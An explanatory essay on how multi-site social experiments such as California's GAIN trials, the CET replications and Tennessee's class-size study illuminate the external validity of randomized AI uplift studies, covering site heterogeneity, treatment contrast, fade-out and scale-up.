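# What Multi-Site Social Experiments Suggest About Generalizing AI Uplift Studies

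## What multi-site experiments and AI uplift studies measure

In a multi-site experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a program or a control group separately within each of several places. Since the 1970s, governments and foundations in the United States have used these experiments to learn whether welfare, job-training and education programs work. In an AI uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without access to an AI tool, then compare how well the two groups perform. Uplift is how much AI access changes people's performance compared with using their other tools alone, and it can be negative.

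Results from both kinds of study often fail to repeat elsewhere. Weiss, Bloom and Brock (2013), in *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Sources of Variation in Program Effects*, cite trials of welfare-to-work programs, which push or help welfare recipients into jobs, at 59 local offices in seven states. The estimated effect on a participant's earnings over two years ranged from a gain of $4,217 at one office to a loss of $1,412 at another. Results of AI trials vary too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who could use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) got over 17 percent of biology problems right, against about 5 percent for beginners with only the internet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, cite a 2025 trial in which AI access did not raise the performance of experienced software developers.

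Someone deciding about a new county, or a new group of AI users, has to guess which of these results to expect. This is a question of external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, places, times and versions of the treatment.

### What a lottery settles

The effect of a program on one person is the difference between two outcomes, the one that follows if the person gets the program and the one that follows if not. Raudenbush and Bloom (2015), in *Learning About and From a Distribution of Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials*, write it as

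B = Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Comparing volunteers with everyone else does not help much, because people who volunteer for job training may already be keener to work.

Random assignment gets around this for averages. If chance alone decides who enters the treatment and control groups, the groups will tend to resemble each other in everything, including traits that no one thought to measure. The control group's average then estimates what the treatment group's average would have been without the program, and subtracting it from the treatment group's actual average gives the average effect. The groups have to be large, and one person's assignment must not change another person's outcome, as happens when a participant passes chatbot answers to a friend in the control group.

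This subtraction measures the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of offering the treatment, whether or not people use it. Suppose a firm randomly offers an AI assistant to 500 of its 1,000 staff. In the offered group 60 percent use it, and in the control group 10 percent use it anyway. On average, the offered group finishes 5 more tasks a month per person, which is the intention-to-treat effect. But the offer raised the share of people using the tool by only 50 percentage points. If it discouraged nobody from using the tool, and didn't affect the output of people whose use it didn't change, the average effect on the people whose use it changed is 5 / 0.5, or 10 tasks a month.

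Which number matters depends on the decision. A manager pricing licenses for the whole staff wants something like the 5, because some of those licenses will go unused. An analyst worried about what a determined person could do with the tool wants something closer to the 10, though that figure excludes enthusiasts who would have used the assistant even without the offer.

The lottery decides who gets the offer among the people who turned up, but it doesn't determine who turned up or which places took part. A site is any place or organization where researchers try out a program or tool, such as a welfare office, school, firm or laboratory. To apply a result to other sites, an analyst has to treat the sites in the trial as a random draw from a larger population. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials*, a guide from a network of field experimenters, warns that researchers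 often choose sites for their availability instead. Raudenbush and Bloom agree that evaluators can rarely sample sites at random. If effects at the willing sites differ from effects at the sites the analyst wants to know about, the resulting error is site selection bias, which randomizing within sites does not remove.

### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose two counties each run a trial so large that chance error hardly matters. In North County, the control group earns $10,000 a year and the program group earns $12,000. In South County, the control group also earns $10,000 but the program group earns $9,000, perhaps because classes keep people out of jobs they would otherwise have taken. The effects are +$2,000 and −$1,000, and the average is +$500. Neither county's effect is close to that average, and a governor who adopted the program statewide because of it would lower earnings in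 South County.

Even the $500 depends on whether one averages over counties or people. If North County has 3,000 eligible people and South County has 1,000, the average county still gains $500, but the average person gains $1,250. EGAP suggests that a state official may care more about the average person, and the head of a single site more about the average site.

Statisticians usually measure such disagreement with the cross-site standard deviation, written τ (the Greek letter tau), which expresses how much the true average effect differs from site to site. Here each county's effect is $1,500 from the average, so τ is $1,500. If the effects in a large state's counties followed a bell curve with this average and this τ, the program would lower earnings in about 37 percent of the counties. If τ were small, the average would be a good forecast for the next county.

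τ concerns true effects, and estimates always scatter more widely, because each one carries its own chance error. The 59 welfare offices would have produced a highest and a lowest estimate even if the programs had worked equally well everywhere. So the gap between −$1,412 and $4,217 probably overstates how far apart the offices really were. By how much is a statistical problem in its own right.

Effects also differ over time. Fade-out is the shrinking of a measured effect over months or years, and it can happen without any loss to the people treated. Suppose a program and its control group have 100 members each. After one year, 60 program members and 40 controls have jobs, an effect of 20 percentage points. Over the next two years, everyone with a job keeps it, and 5 more program members and 20 more controls find work. The effect has shrunk to 5 points, with 65 program members and 60 controls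 employed. The same drop could have come from program members losing their jobs, which would be much worse, and a reader who sees only the difference between the groups cannot tell which happened. If the controls caught up, the program may still have been worth its cost, since its members earned wages for a year or two while the controls were still looking.

### Three reasons why effects differ

Weiss and colleagues group the immediate causes of differing effects into three categories: the people served, the context, and the treatment contrast, which is the difference between what the treatment and control groups actually receive or use.

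The contrast is the cause readers most easily overlook, because it depends on the control group as well as the treatment group. Weiss and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary high schools that test extra guidance counseling.

| School | Sessions attended, program group | Sessions attended, control group | Treatment contrast | Graduation rates, program and control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
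| First | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 sessions | 67% and 66% | 1 point |
| Second | 5.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 sessions | 73% and 62% | 11 points |
| Third | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 sessions | 70% and 69% | 1 point |

Students in the third school's program group got plenty of counseling, but so did its control group, because teachers there urged everyone to attend. The trial could therefore measure little of counseling's effect. An evaluator who looked only at the services the program group received would conclude that counseling hardly works. A contrast in services between the groups is necessary for an effect, though it doesn't guarantee one. Measuring that contrast means recording, for both groups, which services people received, how much, how good they were, and who delivered them and how.

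Comparisons between schools provide weaker evidence than comparisons between groups within each school, because no lottery decided which school got the energetic teachers. Weiss and colleagues treat a pattern across schools as suggestive, and would confirm it by randomly assigning people to larger and smaller doses.

A program's effect also depends on the people it serves, even when the contrast stays the same. Evaluators have long had different hunches about who gains most: the worst off, who have the most room to improve; the best off, who can make better use of the help; or people in the middle. The effect of context is just as hard to predict. A training program may fail when unemployment is 20 percent because there are no jobs to place people in, or when it is 5 percent because people find jobs without the program. In the 59 welfare offices, effects were larger where unemployment was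 low, other things being equal. Context can also change the contrast, as when an after-school program adds little in a neighborhood that already has several.

AI trials vary in the same three ways. Participants may be novices or experts, and may or may not have practice with chatbots. The task is part of the context, and the measured effect of AI can differ between tasks in a single trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants with AI scored 0.413 on a test about human pathogens, while those without it scored 0.104. On a long-form virology test, the scores were 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers also have to work to maintain the contrast between the groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 participants in a wet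 lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological material. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the organizers blocked LLMs on its laptops and on the network. Outside the laboratory, nobody blocks LLMs, and people without the tool under study may well have another one.

### How the method spread

The main account of how this kind of trial took hold in American social policy is *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* (Gueron, 2015). Judith Gueron was research director and later president of MDRC, a nonprofit that ran many of the early studies. She writes that the experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s mostly varied financial terms, such as the tax rate on a guaranteed income, which researchers could control tightly. The National Supported Work Demonstration, which began in 1975, was the first large random-assignment study of an employment program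 at many sites. It offered a year of structured, paid work to former prisoners, former addicts, young school dropouts and mothers who had long been on welfare. The economists Robert Solow and Robert Lampman, who sat on its advisory committee, insisted on assigning people by lottery. Ten sites agreed, partly because the program came with millions of dollars in operating money.

The findings, published in 1980, showed why a control group matters. About two years after assignment, 49.1 percent of the mothers in the program had worked recently, the lowest share of the four groups, compared with 62.6 percent of the school dropouts. In the control group, 40.6 percent of the mothers and 62.6 percent of the dropouts had worked recently. The program had helped the mothers, whom its planners had expected it to help least, and had no measurable effect on the dropouts.

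In 1981, a new law let states write their own work requirements, and the federal government cut most of its evaluation funding. MDRC then used a Ford Foundation grant to set up parallel trials in eight states. The trials covered 28,500 people in ordinary welfare offices. Each state tested its own program, so a difference between two states' effects could come from the program or from the place. MDRC picked states that seemed to represent the range of conditions in the country. Gueron writes that policymakers found this persuasive, "though not in any formal statistical sense."

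Larger trials met stronger resistance. In the second half of the 1980s, California and Florida invited MDRC to evaluate statewide programs, including the California program that later made Riverside County famous. Opponents in California called the researchers Nazis, and headlines in Florida compared the study to the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Legislators eventually accepted the studies, largely because there was not enough money to serve everyone and a lottery seemed a fair way to allocate places. From 1992, the federal government required states that wanted waivers from welfare rules to use random assignment, and within another decade the method had spread to education. In a 2013 count that Raudenbush and Bloom cite, more than two thirds of 175 trials by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, were multi-site.

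The term "uplift" came into AI evaluation through concern about weapons. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described an experiment that randomly assigned 100 biologists and students to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. It reported "mild uplifts" that were not statistically significant. Nine days later, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) listed "human uplift evaluations" among its methods. These studies assess how much more AI would help bad actors carry out harmful tasks than existing tools such as internet search. The term now also covers trials in coding, law and customer service. Paskov and colleagues call it a consensus label but also a misnomer, because some of the studies find no gain.

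Researchers do not yet use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "AI evaluation RCT" (for randomized controlled trial) because "uplift" implies improvement. The same paper describes OpenAI as using "uplift" for differences between model versions, but in the company's 2024 biology study the word plainly meant differences in people's scores. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines "real uplift" as occurring only when AI enables a beginner to perform a complex technical task competently. By that standard, a tool that improved every beginner's work but left them all short of competence would have produced no real uplift.

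## Welfare-to-work in California: one county's success and how the gains faded

California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) program began in 1985 and grew into the largest welfare-to-work program in the United States. It required many recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program for poor parents, to look for work or take classes. The state wrote the rules, but 58 counties ran the program, and they disagreed about its purpose. When MDRC tested GAIN in six of them, Riverside County's version raised single parents' earnings by more than twice the six-county average. Officials elsewhere concluded that welfare offices should push people into jobs quickly, but longer follow-up weakened the case for doing so.

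### One program, six versions

Between March 1988 and June 1990, about 33,000 people entered the trials in Alameda, Butte, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego and Tulare counties. According to Pathways to Work, a federal database of program evaluations, 69 percent of them were single heads of families, usually mothers, and the rest were unemployed heads of two-parent families. GAIN exempted single parents with a child under six, so the results don't cover most mothers of small children.

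The lottery took place around an orientation session, and people who ignored the summons to it never entered the trial. People in the control group did not have to take part in anything. They had no access to GAIN's services for at least three years, though they could enroll in an adult school or community college on their own.

In GAIN, people who had no high school diploma, scored low on a reading or math test, or spoke little English could choose between basic education and job search, but had to move to basic education if the search failed. Everyone else usually began with about three weeks of job search. They first attended a "job club" that taught them how to find openings and handle interviews, then called employers under supervision. Those still without work drew up a career plan with staff and could go on to vocational training, college courses or unpaid work experience. A family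 could lose part of its grant if a participant missed sessions without a good reason. In 1993, a family of three would have lost $120 of its $624 monthly grant.

Within these rules, the counties had plenty of freedom. Riverside's staff told people to take any job quickly, even if it paid badly or didn't interest them. Managers set placement targets for each office and supervisor, and judged staff partly by whether they met them. Each office had a job developer who built relationships with local employers. Riverside was also strict. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2017) reports that about a third of participants there went through an enforcement process in their first year, and 6 percent eventually lost some benefits. Most of the other counties put more weight on building skills and encouraged people to be selective about jobs.

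Education Week (1994) reported MDRC's results after three years. Across the six counties, single parents in the program group earned an average of $1,414, or 22 percent, more over that period than those in the control group. The gain was $3,113, or 49 percent, in Riverside, about $1,800 in San Diego, and about $1,500 each in Alameda and Butte. In Los Angeles and Tulare it was around $300, too small to tell apart from chance. Earnings were low even in Riverside, where the two figures imply that control group members earned about $6,400 over the three years and program group members about $9,500. Many families in every county were still poor.

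### How Riverside became a model

The three-year findings came out in 1994, while Congress and the states were debating welfare reform, and they appealed to people who wanted recipients to start work soon. Officials from other states visited Riverside's offices. California changed GAIN in 1995 to put job search first. Los Angeles rebuilt its education-focused program, which had hardly raised earnings, around quick employment. *The Los Angeles Jobs-First GAIN Evaluation* (Freedman, Mitchell and Navarro, 1999) found larger first-year gains from the new program than from the old one. This is encouraging for the Riverside approach, although the economy was also stronger during the new program.

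In 1996, Congress replaced the old welfare system with grants to the states, work requirements and a five-year limit on federally funded benefits. *What Works in Welfare Reform* (Berlin, 2002) reports that virtually every state then required adults on welfare to work or take part in activities that were mainly job search, a policy known as "work first." Riverside's success does not fully explain these changes. Many legislators had wanted tougher work requirements before any county produced a large effect, and the law went well beyond anything Riverside had tried, since GAIN had no time limit. Berlin calls the act a leap of faith because little evidence existed on several of its main provisions.

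The slogan also simplified what Riverside did. MDRC attributed the county's success to combining its message about employment with greater use of both job search and education. James Riccio, one of MDRC's evaluators, thought basic education might have contributed to the gains, but warned that putting more people into it "will not in and of itself guarantee a payoff." Many Riverside participants attended classes, and about 30 percent of those assigned to basic education also looked for work through the program. A state that copied the message but dropped the classes would not have been running the program MDRC tested.

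Staff in Portland, Oregon, told people to hold out for a good job rather than take any job. A good job meant full-time work with benefits and pay above the minimum wage, and people who needed more skills were first sent to short courses. Portland's program produced some of the largest earnings gains of any welfare-to-work program that MDRC studied. Berlin reports average earnings gains of about $1,150 for programs that mixed job search with education or training based on people's needs, $550 for programs that began with job search and $300 for those that began with education. But these averages again compare different places, and Portland's result strongly affects the average for the mixed programs because there were few of them.

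### Why six counties could not show the cause

The trial did not randomly assign counties to emphasize quick employment. Riverside combined that message with strict enforcement, placement targets, job developers and managers who believed in the approach. Because the trial included only one such county, researchers could not use any statistical method to determine which of these mattered.

The counties also served different people. The share of participants with a high school diploma or equivalent ranged from 17 to 49 percent, and the share who already had a part-time job ranged from 6 to 26 percent. Alameda and Los Angeles enrolled only long-term welfare recipients. Unemployment varied between 4 and 15 percent across the counties and years of the study. Riverside began random assignment in August 1988, while Alameda and Los Angeles began in July 1989, according to ICPSR, an archive of social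 science data. A recession started in mid-1990, so Riverside's earliest participants had almost two years to find work before it, while participants in Alameda and Los Angeles had at most about one.

The treatment contrast also favored job search. Control group members could easily find classes without GAIN, and 23 percent took vocational training or college courses, but organized job search was harder to find. So a small effect in a county that stressed education didn't prove that education was useless.

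*What Works Best for Whom* (Michalopoulos, Schwartz and Adams-Ciardullo) helps show how much of the gap between counties could come from the people they served. It pooled 20 welfare-to-work programs, including all six GAIN counties, and found an average earnings gain of about $500 a year for single parents. The gain was $544 for long-term recipients and $1,106 for people new to welfare. A county serving only new applicants would therefore beat one serving only long-term recipients by about $560 a year, which is less than Riverside's lead of about $950 over Los Angeles. The gains for people with and without a high school diploma, $627 and $430, differed by only about $200. Neither trait alone can account for Riverside's lead, though several traits together might account for much of it.

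Dehejia (2000), in *Was There a Riverside Miracle?*, examined this possibility with a statistical model that allowed for many traits at once. He found that most of the differences between the GAIN sites came from differences in who took part. Using a county's observable characteristics, the model predicted the effect in San Diego well but consistently underestimated the effect in Riverside. So Riverside was probably unusual in some way that the records did not capture.

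Dehejia also distinguished between two kinds of uncertainty, and the distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy a successful site. Suppose that a county's estimated effect is $3,000 with a standard error of $600. The county's own true effect then probably lies between about $1,800 and $4,200, which is clearly above zero. An official in another county has a harder problem, because the same program might have a different true effect there. If such differences have a standard deviation of $1,500, the uncertainty about the next county is

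√(600² + 1,500²) ≈ $1,600

and the likely range runs from about −$200 to $6,200. Those numbers are invented, but Dehejia found the same pattern in the GAIN data. Riverside's effect was statistically significant when he ignored the uncertainty involved in prediction and insignificant when he included it. A program can have worked in one place without giving much assurance about the next.

### Fifty-nine offices instead of six counties

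Riverside was only one site, and an obvious remedy is to study more. In *Linking program implementation and effectiveness*, Bloom, Hill and Riccio (2003) combined GAIN with two other sets of trials, Florida's Project Independence and the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies. The combined data covered 69,399 people at 59 local offices, the same offices whose widely varying effects Weiss and colleagues cited. They examined which office features were associated with larger effects on earnings in the first two years.

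They surveyed front-line staff and supervisors to measure how the offices worked. The surveys covered how strongly an office urged people to take a job quickly, how much personal attention it gave them, how closely it monitored them, how many clients each worker had, and how much the staff agreed with one another. For services, they used client surveys to measure the treatment contrast, which is the program group's participation rate minus the control group's. They also included the local unemployment rate and clients' characteristics.

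Their model had two levels. At the first, random assignment identified each office's effect on earnings, B. At the second, they related those effects to the offices' characteristics:

B = average effect + a × practices + b × service contrast + c × unemployment + unexplained difference

Here a, b and c measure how much the effect changes when an office's practices, services or local unemployment rate change, holding everything else in the model constant. Estimating both levels together kept chance error in small offices from being mistaken for real differences.

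The average effect was about $880 over two years. An office one standard deviation above average in its emphasis on quick employment had an effect about $720 larger, or nearly double the average. One standard deviation more personal attention was associated with an effect about $430 larger, but closer monitoring had no clear benefit. Each additional client per worker was associated with an effect about $4 smaller, so 50 more clients per worker would mean an effect about $200 smaller. The effect was also about $94 smaller for each additional percentage point of unemployment. At that rate, the effect in a county with 15 percent unemployment would be more than $900 smaller than in a county with 5 percent, a difference about as large as the average effect.

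These results supported Riverside's managers, and because they came from dozens of offices, one charismatic director could not have produced them alone. But the lottery assigned clients only within each office, and the offices had chosen their own practices. An office with a clear message about employment may also have had better managers or more employers nearby. Staff who saw their clients finding jobs may have described their office as more focused on jobs, which would reverse cause and effect. And 59 offices are few for a model with about ten office characteristics, some of which tend to occur together.

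In the working paper that preceded the article, *Modeling the Performance of Welfare-to-Work Programs* (2001), the same three researchers found no consistent tendency for programs to help more or less disadvantaged people. Effects were larger for high school graduates, who were less disadvantaged than most, but also for people who had been on welfare continuously for a year and parents of three or more children, who were more disadvantaged. This does not fit easily with Dehejia's conclusion that the mix of participants explained most of the differences between GAIN sites. The two analyses used different collections of sites and different models, and neither could randomly assign people's backgrounds.

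A bigger problem was the two-year limit. Offices that relied more on basic education had smaller effects, by about $16 for each extra percentage point of participation. But we would expect this early on even if education worked well. People in GAIN who took part in job search spent an average of 1.9 months on it, compared with 7.3 months for basic education and 9.3 months for vocational training or college. Someone who is in class for most of a year earns little during that time, so a two-year total includes all of that loss but only the beginning of any later gain.

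### Nine years of earnings

Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman extended the follow-up in four of the GAIN counties to nine years. Riverside took a job-first approach, while Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego gave more weight to education and training. The table compares their estimates for single parents in years seven to nine, as listed in Pathways to Work, with MDRC's early results.

| County | Effect per year, years 1–3 | Effect per year, years 7–9 | Control group's yearly earnings, years 7–9 |
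|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | $1,038 | $411 | $4,174 |
| San Diego | about $600 | $446 | $4,948 |
| Alameda | about $500 | $665 | $5,206 |
| Los Angeles | under $100 | $303 | $3,386 |

Riverside had dropped from first place to third, and its effect had fallen by 60 percent. The drop was larger after inflation, since the later figures are in 1999 dollars. The effects in Alameda and Los Angeles had grown. An official with the first three years of data would have confidently picked Riverside, but the last three years alone would have given little reason to prefer it.

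The new ranking of the counties is no more reliable than the old one, though. Alameda's trial had only 1,205 single parents, against 5,508 in Riverside, so its estimated earnings gain of $665 is very imprecise. The ranking also changes again if we compare employment instead of earnings. In years seven to nine, the program raised the employment rate by 3.8 percentage points in Los Angeles, 1.5 in Riverside, 0.1 in San Diego and not at all in Alameda. If Alameda's earnings gain was real, it must have come from better-paid or longer work among people who would have had jobs anyway. That would fit a program that taught skills, but a small sample from one county is weak evidence for it.

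These figures still compare different populations. Hotz and his colleagues tried to correct for that, using people's characteristics and their records of work and earnings before the trial. They used the control groups to check the adjustment. Nobody in a control group had been through GAIN, so after adjusting for background and local conditions, similar control group members in Riverside and Los Angeles should have earned about the same. The comparison between the two program groups could be trusted only if they did, because that would show the adjustment had removed the differences in who was served. Any remaining difference between the program groups could then more plausibly come from the programs.

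*The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2000) concluded that Riverside's job-first program did better in the early years but that its advantage later disappeared. The version published in 2006 found that the training-first programs did better in the long run, so adjustment and time had together reversed the ranking that made Riverside famous.

There are two reasons to be careful with this reversal. First, the check on control groups can show that people in two counties would have earned similar amounts without a program, but not that they would have responded equally to the same program. Second, Riverside was still the only job-first county, so the estimate for its approach included the effects of anything special about its managers or employers.

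The cleanest comparison of job-first and education-first programs came from the national evaluation, one of Bloom and colleagues' three sources. In Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two programs or to a control group, so participants in both programs faced the same local economy. *How Effective Are Different Welfare-to-Work Approaches?* (Hamilton, Freedman and colleagues, 2001) found that the education-first programs brought no additional economic benefit over five years. Michalopoulos and colleagues report that in these trials the job-first programs raised disadvantaged people's earnings more than the education-first programs did, and everyone else's by about as much.

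That evidence is stronger than the reanalysis of GAIN on which approach works better, because it doesn't depend on making different counties comparable. It doesn't quite contradict the reanalysis, because Hamilton and colleagues followed people for five years and the case for training in GAIN depends on later results. The programs also differed in content. The education-first programs mostly provided basic education, whereas Alameda had also increased access to vocational training and college. Alameda's investment raised earnings substantially but returned less than it cost over MDRC's original follow-up. If the gains continued for nine years, that follow-up may have been too short to judge the investment.

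My overall reading would be a cautious one for either side: 

quick employment raised earnings sooner, and no trial followed people long enough to tell which approach paid more over a working life.

### How a gain disappears

In GAIN, the effect on employment shrank mostly because employment rose in the control group. Across all six counties, 39.6 percent of single parents in the program group worked at some point in the first year, compared with 35.5 percent of the control group. In the fifth year, the figures were 39.4 and 36.4 percent. The effect fell from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points, and the control group's rise accounted for 0.9 points of that 1.1-point drop.

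Over the same period, the average effect on yearly earnings across the six counties grew from $266 to $693. It had not faded by year five, even though Riverside's lead later disappeared.

Control groups can also catch up because they get the treatment. GAIN's counties had to keep control group members out of the program for at least three years. After that, some who were still on welfare could enter it, and the work requirements that followed the 1996 law applied to both groups. The effects in years seven to nine therefore partly compare people who faced a work requirement early with people who faced one late. The same thing happens in an AI trial when a firm gives its control group the tool.

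Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project shows what can happen when the treatment has an end date. Starting in 1992, the project offered a wage supplement to single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick who had been on welfare for at least a year. To get it, they had to leave welfare and find full-time work within a year of the offer. The supplement paid half the difference between a person's earnings and a target, initially $37,000 a year in British Columbia and $30,000 in New Brunswick. A parent in British Columbia who earned $15,000 would have received another $11,000. Payments stopped after three years.

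Just over a third of the people offered the supplement ever received it, but the offer roughly doubled full-time employment at its peak. A little over a year after random assignment, nearly 30 percent of the program group worked full time, compared with about 15 percent of the control group. After four and a half years, when everyone's payments had ended, the two groups had almost the same rate of full-time employment.

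The end of the payments explains only part of the decline. The program group's full-time employment stayed fairly level after its early jump, while the control group's kept rising as its members found work without a supplement. Much of the effect had therefore disappeared before the payments ended. The offer mainly helped people start work sooner, when many would have found jobs later without it, and their families had more income in the meantime.

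The project's designers had hoped that a few years of work would teach people skills or give them a record that employers valued, so that their earnings would stay higher after the supplement ended. MDRC reviewed programs that supplemented earnings and concluded that this did not appear to happen, and that effects diminished over time. The effects were larger and lasted longer among long-term recipients with little education and work experience. This is consistent with catch-up, since a program can make a more lasting difference for people who would have struggled to find work on their own.

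Job Corps had a better chance of changing what people could do. This federal program gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 education and job training, usually while they live at a center. In the mid-1990s, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned about 15,400 eligible applicants nationwide to a program group or a control group. Participants stayed for an average of about eight months. During the first year, the program group earned less than the control group because many of its members were still in training.

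By the fourth year, surveys showed the program group earning about $16 a week more than the control group, a gain of 8 percent. This intention-to-treat estimate includes people who never enrolled. About 73 percent did enroll, so the gain per participant was about $22 a week, or more than $1,100 a year. Tax records covered a longer period and showed smaller gains than the surveys, even for the same years. By about the fifth year, the tax records showed no gain for the full sample, though gains lasted longer for people who had applied at ages 20 to 24.

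Most participants had left Job Corps years before the gains faded, so the end of the program cannot explain the timing. More likely, the control group caught up. About seven in ten of its members also took some education or training during the first four years, and young people's earnings tend to rise quickly with age. It is less clear why the older applicants kept their advantage. They stayed in the program somewhat longer, and staff described them as more motivated, but the lottery did not assign age or motivation.

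## Copying and expanding a success: job training, class size and contract teachers

The officials who copied Riverside relied on one county's results, and few ran their own trials. The evidence is better for other successes, because researchers ran a second trial at new sites or measured the effects when a government expanded the program. The later effects were often smaller. In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List gives five reasons why effects shrink. The first result may have been a fluke, the first participants may have been unusually responsive, or the program may have depended on staff or conditions that are hard to reproduce. Expansion may also affect people outside the program, and maintaining the original quality may become increasingly expensive. The history of job training suggests that effects can also shrink because the control group's alternatives improve.

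### A training center in San Jose

The Center for Employment Training (CET), a community organization in San Jose, California, trained people for particular local jobs. Trainees attended full time, learned at their own pace in rooms that resembled workplaces, and practiced English or math through the tasks of the job. CET admitted people regardless of their test scores, asked employers to help design its courses, and kept trainees on until they found work.

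CET became famous through JOBSTART, a 1980s trial that offered education, training and help with finding work to school dropouts aged 17 to 21 with weak reading skills. Cave, Bos and colleagues (1993), in *JOBSTART*, followed participants at 13 sites for four years. Across all the sites, earnings averaged $17,010 in the program group and $16,796 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At CET, the gain was more than $6,700, and over $6,000 of it came in the last two years.

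Anyone who picks the best of 13 sites should expect part of its lead to be luck. The sites had about 150 people each, and the precision of the overall estimate implies a standard error of roughly $2,500 for a site of that size. Even if JOBSTART had worked equally well everywhere, the best of the 13 estimates would typically have been about $4,000 above the average. Cave and colleagues found that the differences among the sites were not statistically significant. But CET's success is much harder to put down to luck when combined with its result in a separate trial of programs for single mothers from minority groups, where it was the only one of four sites to produce measurable earnings gains. These gains came to $2,062 per person over 30 months, and after five years the program group was still earning almost $100 a month more than the control group.

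Nobody knew which part of the program was responsible for its success. One other JOBSTART site, in Chicago, also taught basic skills as part of job training, and its estimated effect on four-year earnings was negative.

The US Department of Labor paid CET to teach its methods to other organizations, then commissioned a trial at 12 sites. The department invited the first ten replication sites in the East and Midwest; six took part, and four declined or dropped out of the selection. The other six sites were western centers chosen at random from 17 that CET already ran. Between 1995 and 1999, the trial randomly assigned 1,485 out-of-school people aged 16 to 21 to CET or a control group. The control group could not use CET for two years but could train elsewhere.

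*The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World* (Miller, Bos and colleagues, 2005) reports how faithfully each site copied four features of the original: worklike training, intensive participation, close involvement of employers, and a stable organization. Only four sites, all established CET centers in California, rated high on every feature. The other eight rated low on intensive participation. Four of the 12 sites closed before the study ended.

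| Effect of access to CET | Four high-fidelity sites | Eight other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of skills training, first year | +218 | +55 |
| Hours of skills training, four and a half years | +145 | No difference |
| Share with a training certificate, after one year | +30 points | +17 points |
| Share with a training certificate, after four years | +21 points | +7 points |
| Earnings, year 3 | −$1,707 | −$293 |
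| Earnings, year 4 | +$151 | −$684 |
| Earnings, year 5 (annual rate) | +$1,332 | −$719 |

None of these earnings effects is statistically significant. This is easy to understand at the eight weaker sites, since they gave people little training beyond what the control group found for itself. The four faithful sites are harder to explain because they delivered much more training and many more certificates.

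The follow-up at those four sites covered only 332 people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The fifth-year estimate is compatible with a loss of about $1,800 or a gain of about $4,500, and with anything in between. Still, the San Jose program had raised earnings by an average of more than $3,000 a year in years three and four, while the estimates at the faithful sites showed a large loss in year three and almost no effect in year four.

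Part of the explanation is that the new sites served different people in a better economy. JOBSTART had admitted only dropouts who read poorly, while the replication also took high school graduates and ran during the boom of the late 1990s. In the fourth year, 85 percent of the control group at the faithful sites worked at some point, compared with 65 percent across the JOBSTART sites, so CET had less room to raise employment.

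The control group also had better alternatives. Across the 12 sites, 77 percent of control group members had taken part in some education or training by the end of the study. JOBSTART had increased training time in San Jose by 335 hours, more than twice the lasting increase at the faithful replication sites. Miller and colleagues add that many other programs had come to resemble CET, partly because of its early results. CET's success had therefore helped improve the services it was compared with in the second trial.

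CET's training may also have been worth less at the new sites. The sites that copied the program faithfully were mostly rural and lacked San Jose's technology employers. Researchers examined the records of a group of trainees from these sites and found that only 32 percent of those who completed the course got a job that matched it. The trial cannot show how much the trainees, the economy, the alternatives and the courses each contributed to the weaker results, because all four differed from those in San Jose in the 1980s.

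### More classrooms than experienced teachers

Tennessee's Student-Teacher Achievement Ratio experiment, or STAR, began in 1985 and covered kindergarten through third grade. At each of about 80 schools, a lottery assigned children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25. In a 1999 analysis, the economist Alan Krueger found that children scored about four percentile points higher after their first year in a small class, and that their advantage grew a little in later years.

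The lottery also assigned teachers, so those in small classes were about as good, on average, as those in regular classes. The trial therefore measured the effect of smaller classes with teaching quality held constant. A state that shrinks all its classes at once cannot count on teaching quality staying the same.

Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, writes that class-size laws became particularly popular after STAR, and that at least 24 states have required or encouraged limits. Florida set maximum sizes in all grades, although STAR had tested only the first four. California spent more than $1 billion a year in the late 1990s to reduce early-grade classes from 30 pupils to 20. Its new classes were closer in size to Tennessee's regular classes than to its small ones, so California did not really copy the treatment that had worked.

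Cutting class size by a third requires 50% more teachers. A school with 240 children needs 8 teachers for classes of 30 and 12 for classes of 20. One school can fill the four extra posts by hiring from neighboring schools, but a whole state has to find new teachers. *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2002) describes how California's 1996 class-size law added thousands of new teachers when schools in poor communities already had trouble hiring.

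California had no lottery, so Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, used changes in class size that came from the law and from partly accidental year-to-year changes in each grade's enrollment. This let them separate the effect of class size from that of teachers' qualifications. Smaller classes raised scores in math and reading. But the share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification also rose, and this reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many poor, minority students.

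An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a smaller class raises a child's score by 4 points and that having a new teacher instead of an experienced one lowers it by 6. If new teachers take 4 of the school's 12 classes, the average gain is

4 − (4/12 × 6) = 2 points

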